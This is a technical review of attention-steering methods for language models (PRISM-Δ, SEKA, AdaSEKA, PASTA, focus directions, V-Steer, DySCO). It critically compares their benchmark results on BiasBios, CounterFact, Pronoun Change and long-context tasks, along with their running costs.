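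In the three-token row from the Garnett example, stretching the key of "baseball" raised the token's attention weight from 0.245 to 0.705. Suppose PRISM-ΔV also stretches the token's value from (0, 1) to (0, 1.5).

| Part of the output | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0.755 | 0.335 |
| Attention term | −0.461 | +0.406 |
| Content term | 0 | +0.122 |
| Product term | 0 | +0.230 |
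| Steered output | 0.295 | 1.093 |

The second entry now exceeds 1, which a key edit alone could not achieve with these values. The product term is nearly twice the content term because the key edit almost tripled the token's weight. The same value gain therefore has a larger effect when the keys are steered strongly, and a gain tuned without key steering may be too strong when the two are combined.

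Editing the value alone would give (0.755, 0.457). The contribution of "basketball" would stay at 0.665, because a value edit takes no attention away from other tokens. The effect of a value edit also doesn't depend on the sign of the query. Attention weights are never negative, so a positive value gain always pushes the output along the part of the value that the projection keeps, whereas stretching a key can reduce the attention its token receives.

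Ge and colleagues describe PRISM-ΔV as the first method to steer keys and values jointly, which is true only within prompt highlighting. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) had already added vectors to both the keys and the values that a model stores for a prompt. To make small models reason step by step, they took the average difference in keys and values between prompts with and without worked reasoning, and added the same vectors at the last token of every prompt. PRISM-ΔV instead amplifies what is already in the value vector of each highlighted token.

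### How values respond to relevance

To see whether values carry a usable signal, Ge and colleagues computed D, the average shift between the relevant and irrelevant readings, for values as well as keys. Across the 288 KV heads of Qwen3-4B, the key and value shifts correlate at 0.342, so each linearly explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. Many heads have values that respond to relevance but keys that hardly do, and many others show the reverse.

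Key and value shifts also peak at different depths in Qwen3-4B, with keys peaking in the middle layers and values in the late ones. In the first version of the paper, value shifts average 0.307 in the late layers and exceed key shifts from layer 28 of 36 onward. If "late" means the last third of the layers, value shifts average only about 0.05 in the other two thirds.

The balance differs between the model families.

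| Model | Average key shift | Average value shift | Key-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.137 | 0.135 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.174 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.138 | 0.237 | 0.58 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.451 | 0.338 | 1.33 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.509 | 0.420 | 1.21 |

The ratio of key shifts to value shifts falls as Qwen3 models get larger because value shifts increase by about three quarters while key shifts barely change. In both Gemma models, keys shift more than values.

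Ge and colleagues interpret the depth profile to mean that keys direct attention in the middle layers and values enrich the transmitted information in later ones. But the distances are not normalised, and both model families rescale keys, but not values, to a standard size. Value shifts could therefore look larger in late layers, or in larger models, because the value vectors are longer there. Dividing each shift by the typical length of the vector would show whether this is the case.

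PRISM-ΔV makes little use of the depth profile because its head weights are nearly as uniform for values as for keys. With the settings for Qwen3-4B on BiasBios, a head whose values shift by 0.307 gets only about 20% more steering than one whose values shift by 0.05.

A large shift also doesn't mean that stretching the value will help. If the model reads a relevant question first, the value may contain information that the neutral value lacks, and stretching the neutral value can't add it. According to the revised paper, these statistics don't determine the best gains.

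### Accuracy by channel

The clearest comparison is on BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, where Ge and colleagues steered each channel separately.

| Channels steered | Accuracy | Biographies gained, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.80% | – |
| Values only | 82.44% | 132 |
| Keys only | 92.38% | 629 |
| Both | 92.36% | 628 |

Values contain some useful signal, but steering them adds nothing to the effect of steering keys here. The value edit is also small. At the joint variant's value gain of 0.10, it lengthens the chosen part of a typical value by about 7%, compared with 29% for keys.

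The other models and tests mostly favour keys alone.

| Model | BiasBios, keys | BiasBios, both | CounterFact, keys | CounterFact, both | P. Score, keys | P. Score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.38 | 92.36 | 99.14 | 98.08 | 96.18 | 96.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.62 | 89.12 | 99.24 | 98.46 | 99.40 | 99.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.68 | 91.20 | 99.00 | 98.98 | 99.66 | 99.66 |
| Gemma3-4B | 92.90 | 91.64 | 98.10 | 97.68 | 89.08 | 90.16 |
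| Gemma3-12B | 92.22 | 91.94 | 98.86 | 93.40 | 97.94 | 94.54 |

Adding value steering to key steering lowers the score in 12 of the 15 cases, leaves it unchanged in one and raises it in two, both on Pronoun Change. The larger gain is 1.08 points for Gemma3-4B, on a test with 500 items. Key steering alone had already raised that model's score by almost 48 points.

On Lost-in-the-Middle, a long-context retrieval benchmark, steering values as well as keys raised the average score by 0.85 points for Gemma3-4B and 1.14 for Gemma3-12B, but lowered it by 0.57 to 0.86 points for the three Qwen3 models. These figures come from the paper's first version.

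The measured signals don't predict which models benefit from steering values. Qwen3-14B has the strongest value signal relative to its keys, yet it gains nothing on any of the four tests. The only gains of about a point are in the Gemma models, where the value signal is weaker than the key signal.

### The failure on Gemma3-12B

The largest loss, 5.46 points, is for Gemma3-12B on CounterFact. Ge and colleagues have no explanation for it. The published settings suggest that the value edit may not be the main cause.

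The key gain also differs between the two variants, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of steering values. For this model and test, *PRISM-Delta* reports a key gain of 1.10 when only keys are steered and 3.00 when values are steered too. For an average head, the key multiplier rises from about 1.8 to 3.2. On Pronoun Change, where the same model loses 3.40 points, the key gain goes from −0.30 to 0.05, which leaves the keys almost unchanged.

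A sweep in the paper's first version holds the key gain at 1.10 on CounterFact. Gemma3-12B scored 98.86% with key steering alone, 62.42% with a value gain of 0.05 added, and 62.88% with a value gain of 0.10. The smaller value gain lengthens the chosen part of a typical value by about 3%. It would be odd for a 3% increase to lower the score by 36 points and for twice that increase to lower it no further.

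Qwen3-8B shows a smaller version of the same pattern. It scored between 98.40% and 98.48% as the value gain rose from 0.05 to 0.30, but 99.24% when only keys were steered. The sweep used validation items and the key-only scores come from test items. That difference could explain a gap of less than a point, but is unlikely to explain one of 36 points.

A more likely explanation is that the key edit itself differs between the two variants. The instructions in *PRISM-Delta* use different program options and projection files for each. If the joint program applied a weaker key edit, or applied it at another point in the computation, tuning would have to raise the key gain to compensate, as it did for Gemma3-12B. This is conjecture, but running the joint program with a value gain of zero would be an easy test. It should reproduce the key-only score of 98.86%. If it doesn't, the losses in the table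 are weak evidence about the effect of steering values.

### Larger value edits

Value steering has produced much bigger gains in making models obey a system prompt when the user's message contradicts it, for example when the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with V-Steer, a method that needs no learned directions. V-Steer first estimates how much each span contributes, through each head, to the model's first output token. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's, it multiplies the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25.

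Multiplying a token's whole value by 3.5 has the same effect on a head's output as multiplying the token's attention weight by 3.5 without rescaling the row. If V-Steer treated "baseball" as the privileged span in the Garnett row and "basketball" as its rival, the head's output would change from (0.755, 0.335) to (0.256, 0.947), with every attention weight unchanged.

On simple conflicts, V-Steer raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Across three models and several prompt formats, the share rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. Zeng and colleagues also tested PASTA's attention reweighting with the same tuning budget, and it reached 58% to 79%, below V-Steer in every setting. They didn't compare V-Steer with key editing, so the result doesn't show that values are a better target than keys.

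Unlike PRISM-ΔV, V-Steer makes edits far larger than a 7% stretch and weakens the rival span as well as strengthening the favoured one. These differences probably matter more than the choice of channel. In a simpler version that treats the entire system and user messages as the two spans, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system instruction 42.5% of the time without suppression and 82.9% with it. But suppressing the user's message also weakens the task it contains. At the default strength, this version lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.1% to 57.6%.

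Users of prompt highlighting mark only the text that matters, so PRISM-ΔV has no marked competing span to suppress. Key steering partly compensates by drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt. Steering values alone does not reduce the influence of the competing text, which may be one reason it had so little effect on BiasBios.

The kind of task may matter too. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) steered queries and values separately in *DISCO* by adding a vector for a concept such as truthfulness. Changing the queries redistributes attention, while a vector added to every value passes unchanged into the head's output because the attention weights sum to one. They tested both methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

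| Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA | Unsteered | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, correct | 72.0% | 84.4% | 79.0% |
| Free answers, true and informative | 46.1% | 65.8% | 83.1% |

Torop and colleagues suggest that steering queries suits multiple choice because both answers are already in the prompt, so the model only has to attend to the right one. CounterFact is similar, since its prompts often contain both facts. Pronoun Change instead requires the model to write a full text, and it is the only one of the three short-prompt tests where adding values ever helped PRISM-Δ. The parallel is loose, because values also helped the Gemma models with long-context retrieval, and because a truthfulness vector adds content of its own, which a highlighting edit is not supposed to do.

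On accuracy alone, there is little reason to turn on value steering by default, though its effect on fluency could change that decision. It is worth trying when the marked text is an instruction to rewrite or produce something and key steering still leaves many errors, as with Gemma3-4B on Pronoun Change. On CounterFact and BiasBios, where the marked text states the fact the model should use, steering keys alone did better with all five models. For retrieval from long prompts, the results favour keys alone on Qwen3 and keys plus values on Gemma 3. Anyone who uses value steering should tune it against a key-only run on the same validation items. On Gemma3-12B, they should first check that the joint program matches the key-only run when the value gain is zero.

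## Vectors trained to find relevant text without user marks

SEKA and PRISM-Δ steer only the tokens a user has marked, but someone asking a question about 20 documents usually doesn't know which one contains the answer. Focus directions, a 2025 method, need no marks. Training produces two vectors for each attention head, one added to the keys and one to the queries at every token. The head should then attend more to relevant text.

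### Contextual heads

The researchers first looked for heads that already attend to the right text. They gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents each, only one of which was useful. For each head, they measured the share of attention that the useful document received while the model wrote its answer:

$$S_C = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\,\sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij}$$

Here *C* is the set of tokens in the useful document and *R* is the set of tokens in the answer. Heads with a high score are called contextual heads. Only 37 of the model's 672 heads scored above 0.1. A head that spread its attention evenly over 20 documents of equal length would score at most 0.05.

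Even the best heads are not very selective. On average, the five highest-scoring heads put about 20% of their attention on the useful document, 15% on the most attended distractor, and 45% on all 19 distractors together. Contextual heads also differ from retrieval heads, which copy text into the answer. Only five heads are in the top 20 of both kinds.

### The test with labelled documents

The researchers tested whether more attention to the useful document would improve the answers, using labels to identify that document. If the document receives a total share π of a head's attention, their edit changes the share to $\pi^\tau$ and rescales the rest of the row so that it still sums to 1. The share rises when τ is below 1 and falls when τ is above 1. At τ = 0.1, a share of 20% becomes 85%.

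| Condition | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All 20 documents, no edit | 0.59 |
| Useful document alone | 0.847 |
| 19 distractors alone | 0.276 |
| All 20, attention raised in the top 20 heads | 0.916 |
| All 20, attention lowered in the top 20 heads | 0.320 |

Steering twenty heads is therefore enough to make the model answer almost as if the useful document were missing, or better than if it were the only document. The second result is possible because the five best heads give the useful document only about half of their attention even when it is alone, which leaves room to raise it.

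Editing more heads lowered accuracy. With τ = 0.1 in 600 heads, it fell below the unedited model's 0.59. At that setting, any head that gave the document 1% of its attention now gives it 63%. Editing fewer than 20 random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and editing 50 lowered it. Above 400, random heads did about as well as contextual ones, which is unsurprising because 400 random heads out of 672 include about 12 of the top 20 on average.

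### Training the vectors

In ordinary use there are no labels, so the researchers trained vectors to raise attention without them. They gave the model each training question with only the useful document, let it write an answer, and stored every head's queries and keys for the whole text. They then added a vector $f_Q$ to the queries and $f_K$ to the keys, recalculated the attention weights, and adjusted both vectors by gradient descent to minimise

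$$L = -S_C$$

The model's own parameters stay fixed. When the model is in use, a strength λ scales both vectors:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(q_i + \lambda f_Q)\cdot(k_j + \lambda f_K)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Multiplying out the product gives

$$q_i\cdot k_j + \lambda\, f_Q\cdot k_j + \left(\lambda\, q_i\cdot f_K + \lambda^2 f_Q\cdot f_K\right)$$

The bracketed part is the same for every token *j* in the row, so softmax cancels it. Torop and colleagues prove more generally that adding one vector to every key leaves attention unchanged, but their proof leaves out position encoding. If the software adds $f_K$ before the rotation, the vector can increase attention to tokens at certain distances, but its effect still can't depend on a token's content. Running the method without $f_K$ would show whether the vector contributes anything.

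Any useful effect must therefore come from the query vector. It changes a token's score by $\lambda f_Q \cdot k_j/\sqrt d$, and *Don't Lose Focus* derives the same term for any vector added to queries. This amount depends only on the token's key. In the training prompts the question comes after the document, so document keys can't reflect the question. With prompts in that order, the query vector can capture what document text tends to look like, or which kinds of words tend to hold answers, but not which document answers a given question. The training prompts also contained no distractors. The model still relies on the original product of query and key to tell the documents apart.

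### Taking attention from the first tokens

Most of the extra attention comes from attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little information. The sink is usually the first token. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often puts more than half of its attention on the first token in all but the two lowest layers, according to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023).

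*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) explains sinks as a side effect of softmax. A head often has nothing to contribute, but its weights must still add up to one, so they go where they interfere least with predicting the next word. Consistent with this, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used unnormalised sigmoid attention instead of softmax. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proposes that sinks actively keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

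On either account, attention on a sink serves a purpose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) treats it as a head's rate of abstention. Moving that attention to the documents makes a head contribute when it would otherwise have abstained. This helps if the head was abstaining too often, and hurts if the documents contained nothing relevant to it.

The table shows how attention in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct changes as steering strength increases in the top 20 heads. The attention figures are averages over the five best heads, calculated from the published values.

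| Strength | Useful document | Most attended distractor | All distractors | Sink | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 59.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 67.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 65.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 45.8% |

Accuracy peaks at 67.1%, at a strength of 0.3. Up to 0.4, the useful document gains far more attention than the distractors do. A vector that raised attention to all document text equally would have increased both by the same factor, so this one may act more strongly on names, dates and other words that the heads already attend to in the useful document. By 0.5 the sink gets almost no attention, so any further gain for one document has to come mainly from the others. At 1.0 a single distractor gets about as much attention as the useful document.

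This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical row of three tokens with original scores of 3 for the sink, 2 for a useful word and 1 for a distractor. At full strength the query vector adds −4, 2 and 3 to these scores, so it happens to match the distractor slightly better than the useful word.

| Strength | Sink | Useful word | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.574 | 0.348 |
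| 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The added part of the score grows while the part that reflects the question stays the same size. Eventually, small accidental differences in how well words match the vector outweigh the effect of the question.

Steering more heads at full strength lowers the score, even though the researchers trained the vectors at that strength (1.0). Steering only the best head gives 64.0%, steering 20 gives 45.8% and steering 100 gives 3.1%. The training loss rewards attention rather than correct answers. Training also used stored activations from the unsteered model, so each head's vectors were learned without steering in the other heads.

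Llama is also the most fragile of the three models tested. With 20 heads at full strength, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.0%, up from 66.6% unsteered, and Ministral-8B-Instruct scored 69.4%, up from 65.2%. Both did best with 20 heads at a strength of 0.5, where they scored 73.8% and 72.4%. The researchers ran these sweeps on the test questions, so the best scores are probably a little too high, though neighbouring settings gave similar ones.

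The best score without labels is far below the 91.6% that Llama reached with labels. The researchers caution against comparing the two scores directly, because some distractors also contain a reasonable answer.

### Mixed results on longer tasks

The researchers then tried the vectors on five categories of HELMET, a suite of long-context tests: recalling planted facts, answering questions from retrieved passages, ranking passages, learning a classification from many examples in the prompt, and answering questions about long documents. They tested strengths of 0.2 and −0.2 in the top 10 and top 20 heads. For two base models, which lack instruction tuning, they used the vectors from the models' tuned versions and left out the long-document category.

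The table gives the average score with a strength of 0.2 in the top 10 heads, for prompts of about 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

| Model | 32k, unsteered | 32k, steered | 64k, unsteered | 64k, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.50 | 61.83 | 53.46 | 54.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.30 | 54.58 | 48.80 | 47.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.24 | 63.17 | 42.30 | 42.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.77 | 60.18 | 41.46 | 42.17 |
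| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 60.51 | 60.54 | 36.12 | 36.05 |

On average, the vectors have very little effect. The researchers point out that a positive or negative strength improved scores in 34 of 48 task categories, but each category had four steered runs, and only one had to beat the single unsteered score. If steering only moved scores at random, the best of four runs would beat the unsteered score four times in five, or in about 38 of 48 categories.

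Scores on individual tasks changed much more, and in both directions. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, a strength of −0.2 in 20 heads raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 41% to 52% on TREC Fine, which asks the model to sort questions into detailed types after seeing many examples. A strength of 0.2 lowered it to 34%. The −0.2 setting also raised the score on multiple-choice questions about long documents from 31% to 41%, but lowered the score on a recall task with long random identifiers from 82% to 55%.

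The vectors come from questions where one document holds the answer. Sorting a question by type draws on many examples at once, so concentrating attention may hurt performance. That would explain the negative strengths, although the scores on these tasks are noisy and some of the reversals could be chance. Anyone using focus directions would have to test both signs on their own task.

### What a mark adds

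SEKA stretches the keys of marked text using projections computed by matrix decomposition of synthetic prompts. This requires no gradient training, but the user must mark a span in every prompt. Focus directions are added vectors that require gradient training on questions with a known useful document, after which the user doesn't have to mark any text. With both methods, someone still has to choose the strength and the number of heads.

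SEKA and focus directions also fail differently. SEKA emphasises the wrong passage if the user marks it, and can lower attention to the right one if a query points away from the stretched direction. But it does not change the keys of unmarked text. Focus directions change the scores of all text, so a distractor that happens to match the query vector gains attention.

A fixed vector also can't adapt when the text relevant to a question changes from one step to the next. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by choosing which tokens to highlight again for every word the model writes. It averages the attention of a few retrieval heads, selects the tokens that receive most of it, and adds the same bias to those tokens' attention scores in every head. The selection depends on the model's current queries, so it can take the question into account. The method needs neither user marks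 nor training. On two long-context benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-8B's scores by up to 25% in relative terms. Selecting the tokens adds about 60% to the computation for each generated word, but this is a small part of the total when the prompt is very long.

Both of these unmarked methods rely on the model's estimate of what is relevant, which does not always match what the user wants. Both statements in the Garnett prompt are relevant to his profession, so without a user's mark to show which one the model should follow, extra attention to relevant text could favour either.

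## Accuracy gains, running cost and robustness

When the user has marked the right text, steering can change a model's answers far more than the methods without marked text did. The table covers three of the five models that both Li and colleagues and Ge and colleagues tested. All three are base models, without instruction tuning. The PRISM-Δ scores come from Ge and colleagues and the rest from Li and colleagues. All scores are percentages: the efficacy score for CounterFact, accuracy for BiasBios and the P. Score for Pronoun Change.

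| Model and test | Unsteered | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 45.00 | 57.70 | 97.16 | 99.02 | 98.90 | 99.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios | 79.84 | 82.94 | 89.58 | 91.02 | 91.86 | 92.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, Pronoun Change | 93.14 | 95.76 | 95.82 | 95.18 | 94.54 | 96.18 |
| Qwen3-14B, CounterFact | 37.56 | 45.52 | 76.84 | 98.92 | 99.00 | 99.00 |
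| Qwen3-14B, BiasBios | 85.22 | 90.94 | 88.46 | 90.28 | 91.22 | 91.68 |
| Qwen3-14B, Pronoun Change | 98.42 | 98.86 | 90.98 | 98.66 | 99.88 | 99.66 |
| Gemma3-12B, CounterFact | 45.34 | 48.72 | 68.30 | 98.86 | 92.48 | 98.86 |
| Gemma3-12B, BiasBios | 91.26 | 92.90 | 94.72 | 93.04 | 91.14 | 92.22 |
| Gemma3-12B, Pronoun Change | 93.92 | 95.78 | 68.47 | 97.70 | 96.88 | 97.94 |

The largest gains are on CounterFact, where SEKA raises Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 45% to 99%. Asterisks alone raise it to 58%. But scores this close to 100% can't be used to rank the methods that edit keys. PRISM-Δ gets only 6 more of the 5,000 prompts right than SEKA on Qwen3-4B, and at most 8 more on any of the five models.

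BiasBios separates the methods better, and on it the advantage of steering over asterisks depends on the model. On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, SEKA beats asterisks by about 8 points and PRISM-Δ by about 9 points over the same asterisk baseline. On Qwen3-14B, asterisks beat SEKA by 0.66 points but trail PRISM-Δ by 0.74. On Gemma3-12B, they trail SEKA by 0.14 but beat both PRISM-Δ and AdaSEKA. With 5,000 biographies, differences this small could be chance. Still, in the largest model of each family, asterisks alone give about 90% of the better steering method's gain. Li and colleagues delete the asterisks before steering, so their results don't show whether combining them with steering would work better.

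PASTA, the oldest steering method in the table, gives Gemma3-12B its best score on BiasBios. It is also the least predictable method, and it lowers the same model's score on Pronoun Change by 25 points.

On Pronoun Change, the Qwen3 models already score 93% or more without steering, which leaves little room for improvement, and asterisks beat SEKA on two of the three models. Gemma3-4B, by contrast, scores only 41.34% without steering. SEKA raises this to 81.53%, PRISM-Δ to 89.08% and AdaSEKA to 93.76%, while asterisks lower it to 38.86%.

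### Nineteen wins in twenty

Ge and colleagues report that their methods match or exceed the best existing method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test, counting Lost-in-the-Middle as the fourth test. Two of the 19 are ties. The count also takes the better of PRISM-Δ and PRISM-ΔV each time and leaves out AdaSEKA. Recounting from the published scores gives:

| Methods entered | Rivals | Matched or exceeded |
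|---|---|---|
| Better of PRISM-Δ and PRISM-ΔV | Without AdaSEKA | 19 of 20 |
| PRISM-Δ only | Without AdaSEKA | 18 of 20 |
| Better of PRISM-Δ and PRISM-ΔV | With AdaSEKA | 14 of 20 |
| PRISM-Δ only | With AdaSEKA | 13 of 20 |

The last two rows are generous to PRISM-Δ, because AdaSEKA has no published Lost-in-the-Middle averages and so could not win there.

Ge and colleagues exclude AdaSEKA from the main comparison because it needs 15.59 GB of extra memory. Li and colleagues measured that figure while processing ten long prompts at once. With one prompt at a time, AdaSEKA needed 1.51 GB more than the unsteered model. The exclusion makes sense for a busy server, but less so for someone running single prompts.

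The count also uses one headline metric per test. On CounterFact that is the efficacy score. SEKA leads on several of the paraphrase scores.

Another problem with the BiasBios comparison is that PRISM-Δ and SEKA were probably tested on different biographies in four of the five cases. Four of the SEKA scores that Ge and colleagues list are identical to those of Li and colleagues to the second decimal, although the two groups describe different test biographies. Ge and colleagues probably copied these scores instead of running SEKA again. The effect is likely to be small, since each unsteered Qwen3 model's scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.14 points. For Qwen3-4B, Ge and colleagues did compare the methods on the same biographies, and PRISM-Δ scored 1.46 points higher.

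They also don't say whether the 500 biographies they used for tuning are separate from the 5,000 they used for testing. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the tuning items are numbers 4,500 to 4,999, which would fall inside that test set.

### Finding an answer among 30 passages

In the Lost-in-the-Middle test, Li and colleagues tried SEKA on three Qwen3 models, marking either the middle passages or all of them. Marking the middle passages turned the usual dip in accuracy there into a peak. Marking every passage could make the dip slightly worse, because accuracy improved mostly for answers near the beginning or end. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered model with either marking.

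A likely reason for the deeper dip is that stretching every key exaggerates the model's existing differences in attention. If a passage at the end has an attention score of 2 and one in the middle has a score of 1, they split the attention 73% to 27%. Multiplying both scores by 1.5 changes the split to 82% to 18%. Someone who doesn't know where the answer is might well mark everything and get this result.

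Ge and colleagues marked only the middle passages, and the table gives their average scores.

| Model | Unsteered | SEKA | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.47 | 49.14 | 51.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.69 | 50.29 | 52.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.13 | 60.86 | 62.57 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.36 | 47.71 | 49.29 |
| Gemma3-12B | 51.64 | 55.57 | 54.43 |

SEKA raises average accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and PRISM-Δ raises it by 3 to 6. These modest averages include the first and last positions, where all the marked passages are distractors. If accuracy at those two positions stayed the same, PRISM-Δ's 5.96-point average gain on Qwen3-4B would mean an average gain of about 8 points across the other five. If accuracy fell at those two positions, the gain across the other five would be larger.

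Marking only the passage with the answer would be closer to what a user does, and might help much more.

### Instruction-tuned models

Most people use instruction-tuned models. Ge and colleagues tested three, and PRISM-Δ beat SEKA on all three short benchmarks with each one. The table shows two of these models alongside their base versions.

| Model and test | Base, unsteered | Base, PRISM-Δ | Tuned, unsteered | Tuned, SEKA | Tuned, PRISM-Δ |
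|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 39.04 | 99.24 | 54.76 | 99.22 | 99.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, BiasBios | 76.22 | 89.62 | 83.46 | 91.28 | 92.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, Pronoun Change | 98.00 | 99.40 | 98.86 | 99.12 | 99.54 |
| Gemma3-4B, CounterFact | 55.04 | 98.10 | 68.36 | 98.42 | 98.56 |
| Gemma3-4B, BiasBios | 89.90 | 92.90 | 91.24 | 93.18 | 93.72 |
| Gemma3-4B, Pronoun Change | 41.34 | 89.08 | 78.46 | 89.72 | 93.18 |

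Steering still helps the tuned models, but the gain is smaller in every row because they start from higher scores. On Pronoun Change, the gain for Gemma3-4B falls from 48 points to 15. Much of the base model's gain came from making up for its weak instruction following.

This experiment has no asterisk baseline, which matters more here than for base models. An instruction-tuned model might also respond to a sentence telling it to rely on the marked text. Until someone tests both the asterisks and the instruction, it is unclear how much of the tuned models' gain requires access to their keys.

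Ge and colleagues also built these projections in a slightly odd way, recording the keys at the first token of the model's reply instead of at the answer words in the text. The method then applies the resulting directions to marked words in the prompt. This works about as well, which suggests the exact source of the directions may not matter much. That would fit the high scores that random directions reached in some models.

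### Automatic and noisy marks

In the standard tests, the marked span is always the one the designers intended. To test the method without that help, Ge and colleagues had three retrieval programs choose the span for Qwen3-4B. BM25 ranks text by the words it shares with a query, while Contriever and BGE-M3 are neural networks that compare meanings. Recall is the share of the reference span that the program marked.

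| Chosen by | BiasBios recall | BiasBios gain kept | Lost-in-the-Middle recall | Lost-in-the-Middle gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58% | 53% | 48% | 40% |
| Contriever | 68% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| BGE-M3 | 76% | 88% | 72% | 81% |

With BGE-M3, BiasBios accuracy is 90.86%, compared with 79.80% unsteered and 92.38% with the reference span. This is encouraging, but marking is easy to automate on BiasBios because the reference span is always the first sentence. Recall also doesn't measure how much irrelevant text a program marks.

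The Lost-in-the-Middle result is harder to interpret because the reference span appears to be the whole block of 22 middle passages, since its score, 51.43%, is the same as in the experiment that marked that block. If so, a recall of 72% would mean the program marked about 16 of the 22, whereas a program that marked only the passage with the answer would have a recall of about 5%. A better test would measure how often the program marked the passage with the answer and how many other passages it marked.

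In a separate experiment on BiasBios, Ge and colleagues replaced some of the marked tokens with irrelevant ones from elsewhere in the text. Accuracy fell from 92.38% to 91.42% with 10% of the tokens replaced, and to 89.75% with 20%, which still leaves about four fifths of the gain. A few stray words therefore do limited harm, but marking the wrong fact is a more serious error. A user who marked the old fact in a CounterFact prompt would steer the model towards the wrong answer, and a more effective method should make the result worse.

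Steering can also hurt performance when the model would have followed the text anyway. Zeng and colleagues tested their value-editing method, V-Steer, on cases where the system and user instructions agreed. Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 55.6% to 53.6%, and its score on one of the safety tests fell by 8.6 points. These numbers don't apply to key steering, which makes much smaller edits. The same check would be useful for SEKA and PRISM-Δ, since the text marked in their main benchmarks is mostly text that the model needs.

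### Projections from another task

Ge and colleagues also swapped projections between BiasBios and CounterFact, keeping the gain they had tuned for the target task. The last column below shows Li and colleagues' scores for random projections in the heads selected using SEKA.

| Model and target test | Unsteered | Target's own projection | Other task's projection | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
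| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 45.00 | 99.14 | 94.86 | 94.96 |
| Qwen3-4B, BiasBios | 79.80 | 92.38 | 87.42 | 86.62 |
| Gemma3-4B, CounterFact | 55.04 | 98.10 | 91.24 | 95.14 |
| Gemma3-4B, BiasBios | 89.90 | 92.90 | 91.08 | 85.60 |

Projections borrowed from the other task keep most of the accuracy gain on three of the four rows. But on Qwen3-4B they do about as well as random projections, and on CounterFact with Gemma3-4B they do worse than random ones. Only the last row suggests that learning from one task helps with the other. The random projections used SEKA's gains and heads, so the comparison is approximate.

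It is also unclear why swapping should worsen Qwen3-4B's performance at all. In the published set-up, the projections for both tasks come from the same 100 synthetic examples with the same energy threshold of 0.998, so they should be identical. The only listed difference is the δ in the head weights, which changes the average head's weight by less than 4%. Yet Ge and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.60 to 0.64 between the two sets of projections. Either the projections used other data or some setting is missing from the description. *PRISM-Delta* provides separate files for each task, so anyone can compare them.

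The choice of synthetic examples matters less. With five random subsets of 70 examples, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BiasBios stayed between 92.08% and 92.22%. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 200 raised accuracy by 0.02 points. The subsets overlap heavily and all come from the same set of GPT-4o sentences, so these results don't show how the method would respond to examples of a different kind.

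### Time and memory

Li and colleagues measured running costs on Qwen3-8B with 100 prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, using an Nvidia GH200 processor.

| Method | Time per prompt | Relative time | Extra memory, ten prompts at once | Extra memory, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.55 s | 1.00 | – | – |
| SEKA | 0.58 s | 1.05 | 0.03 GB | 0.03 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 s | 1.49 | 15.59 GB | 1.51 GB |
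| PASTA | 1.58 s | 2.87 | 23.12 GB | not reported |
| Selective Prompt Anchoring | 5.87 s | 10.67 | can't run in batches | 0.99 GB |

SEKA adds very little overhead, even though it was steering most of the KV heads. PASTA's overhead is large because it has to store the attention weights. For ten prompts of this length, the attention weights of a single layer with 32 query heads take up about 12 GB in 16-bit numbers. Storing the attention scores as well would bring the total to about 24 GB, close to the increase that Li and colleagues measured.

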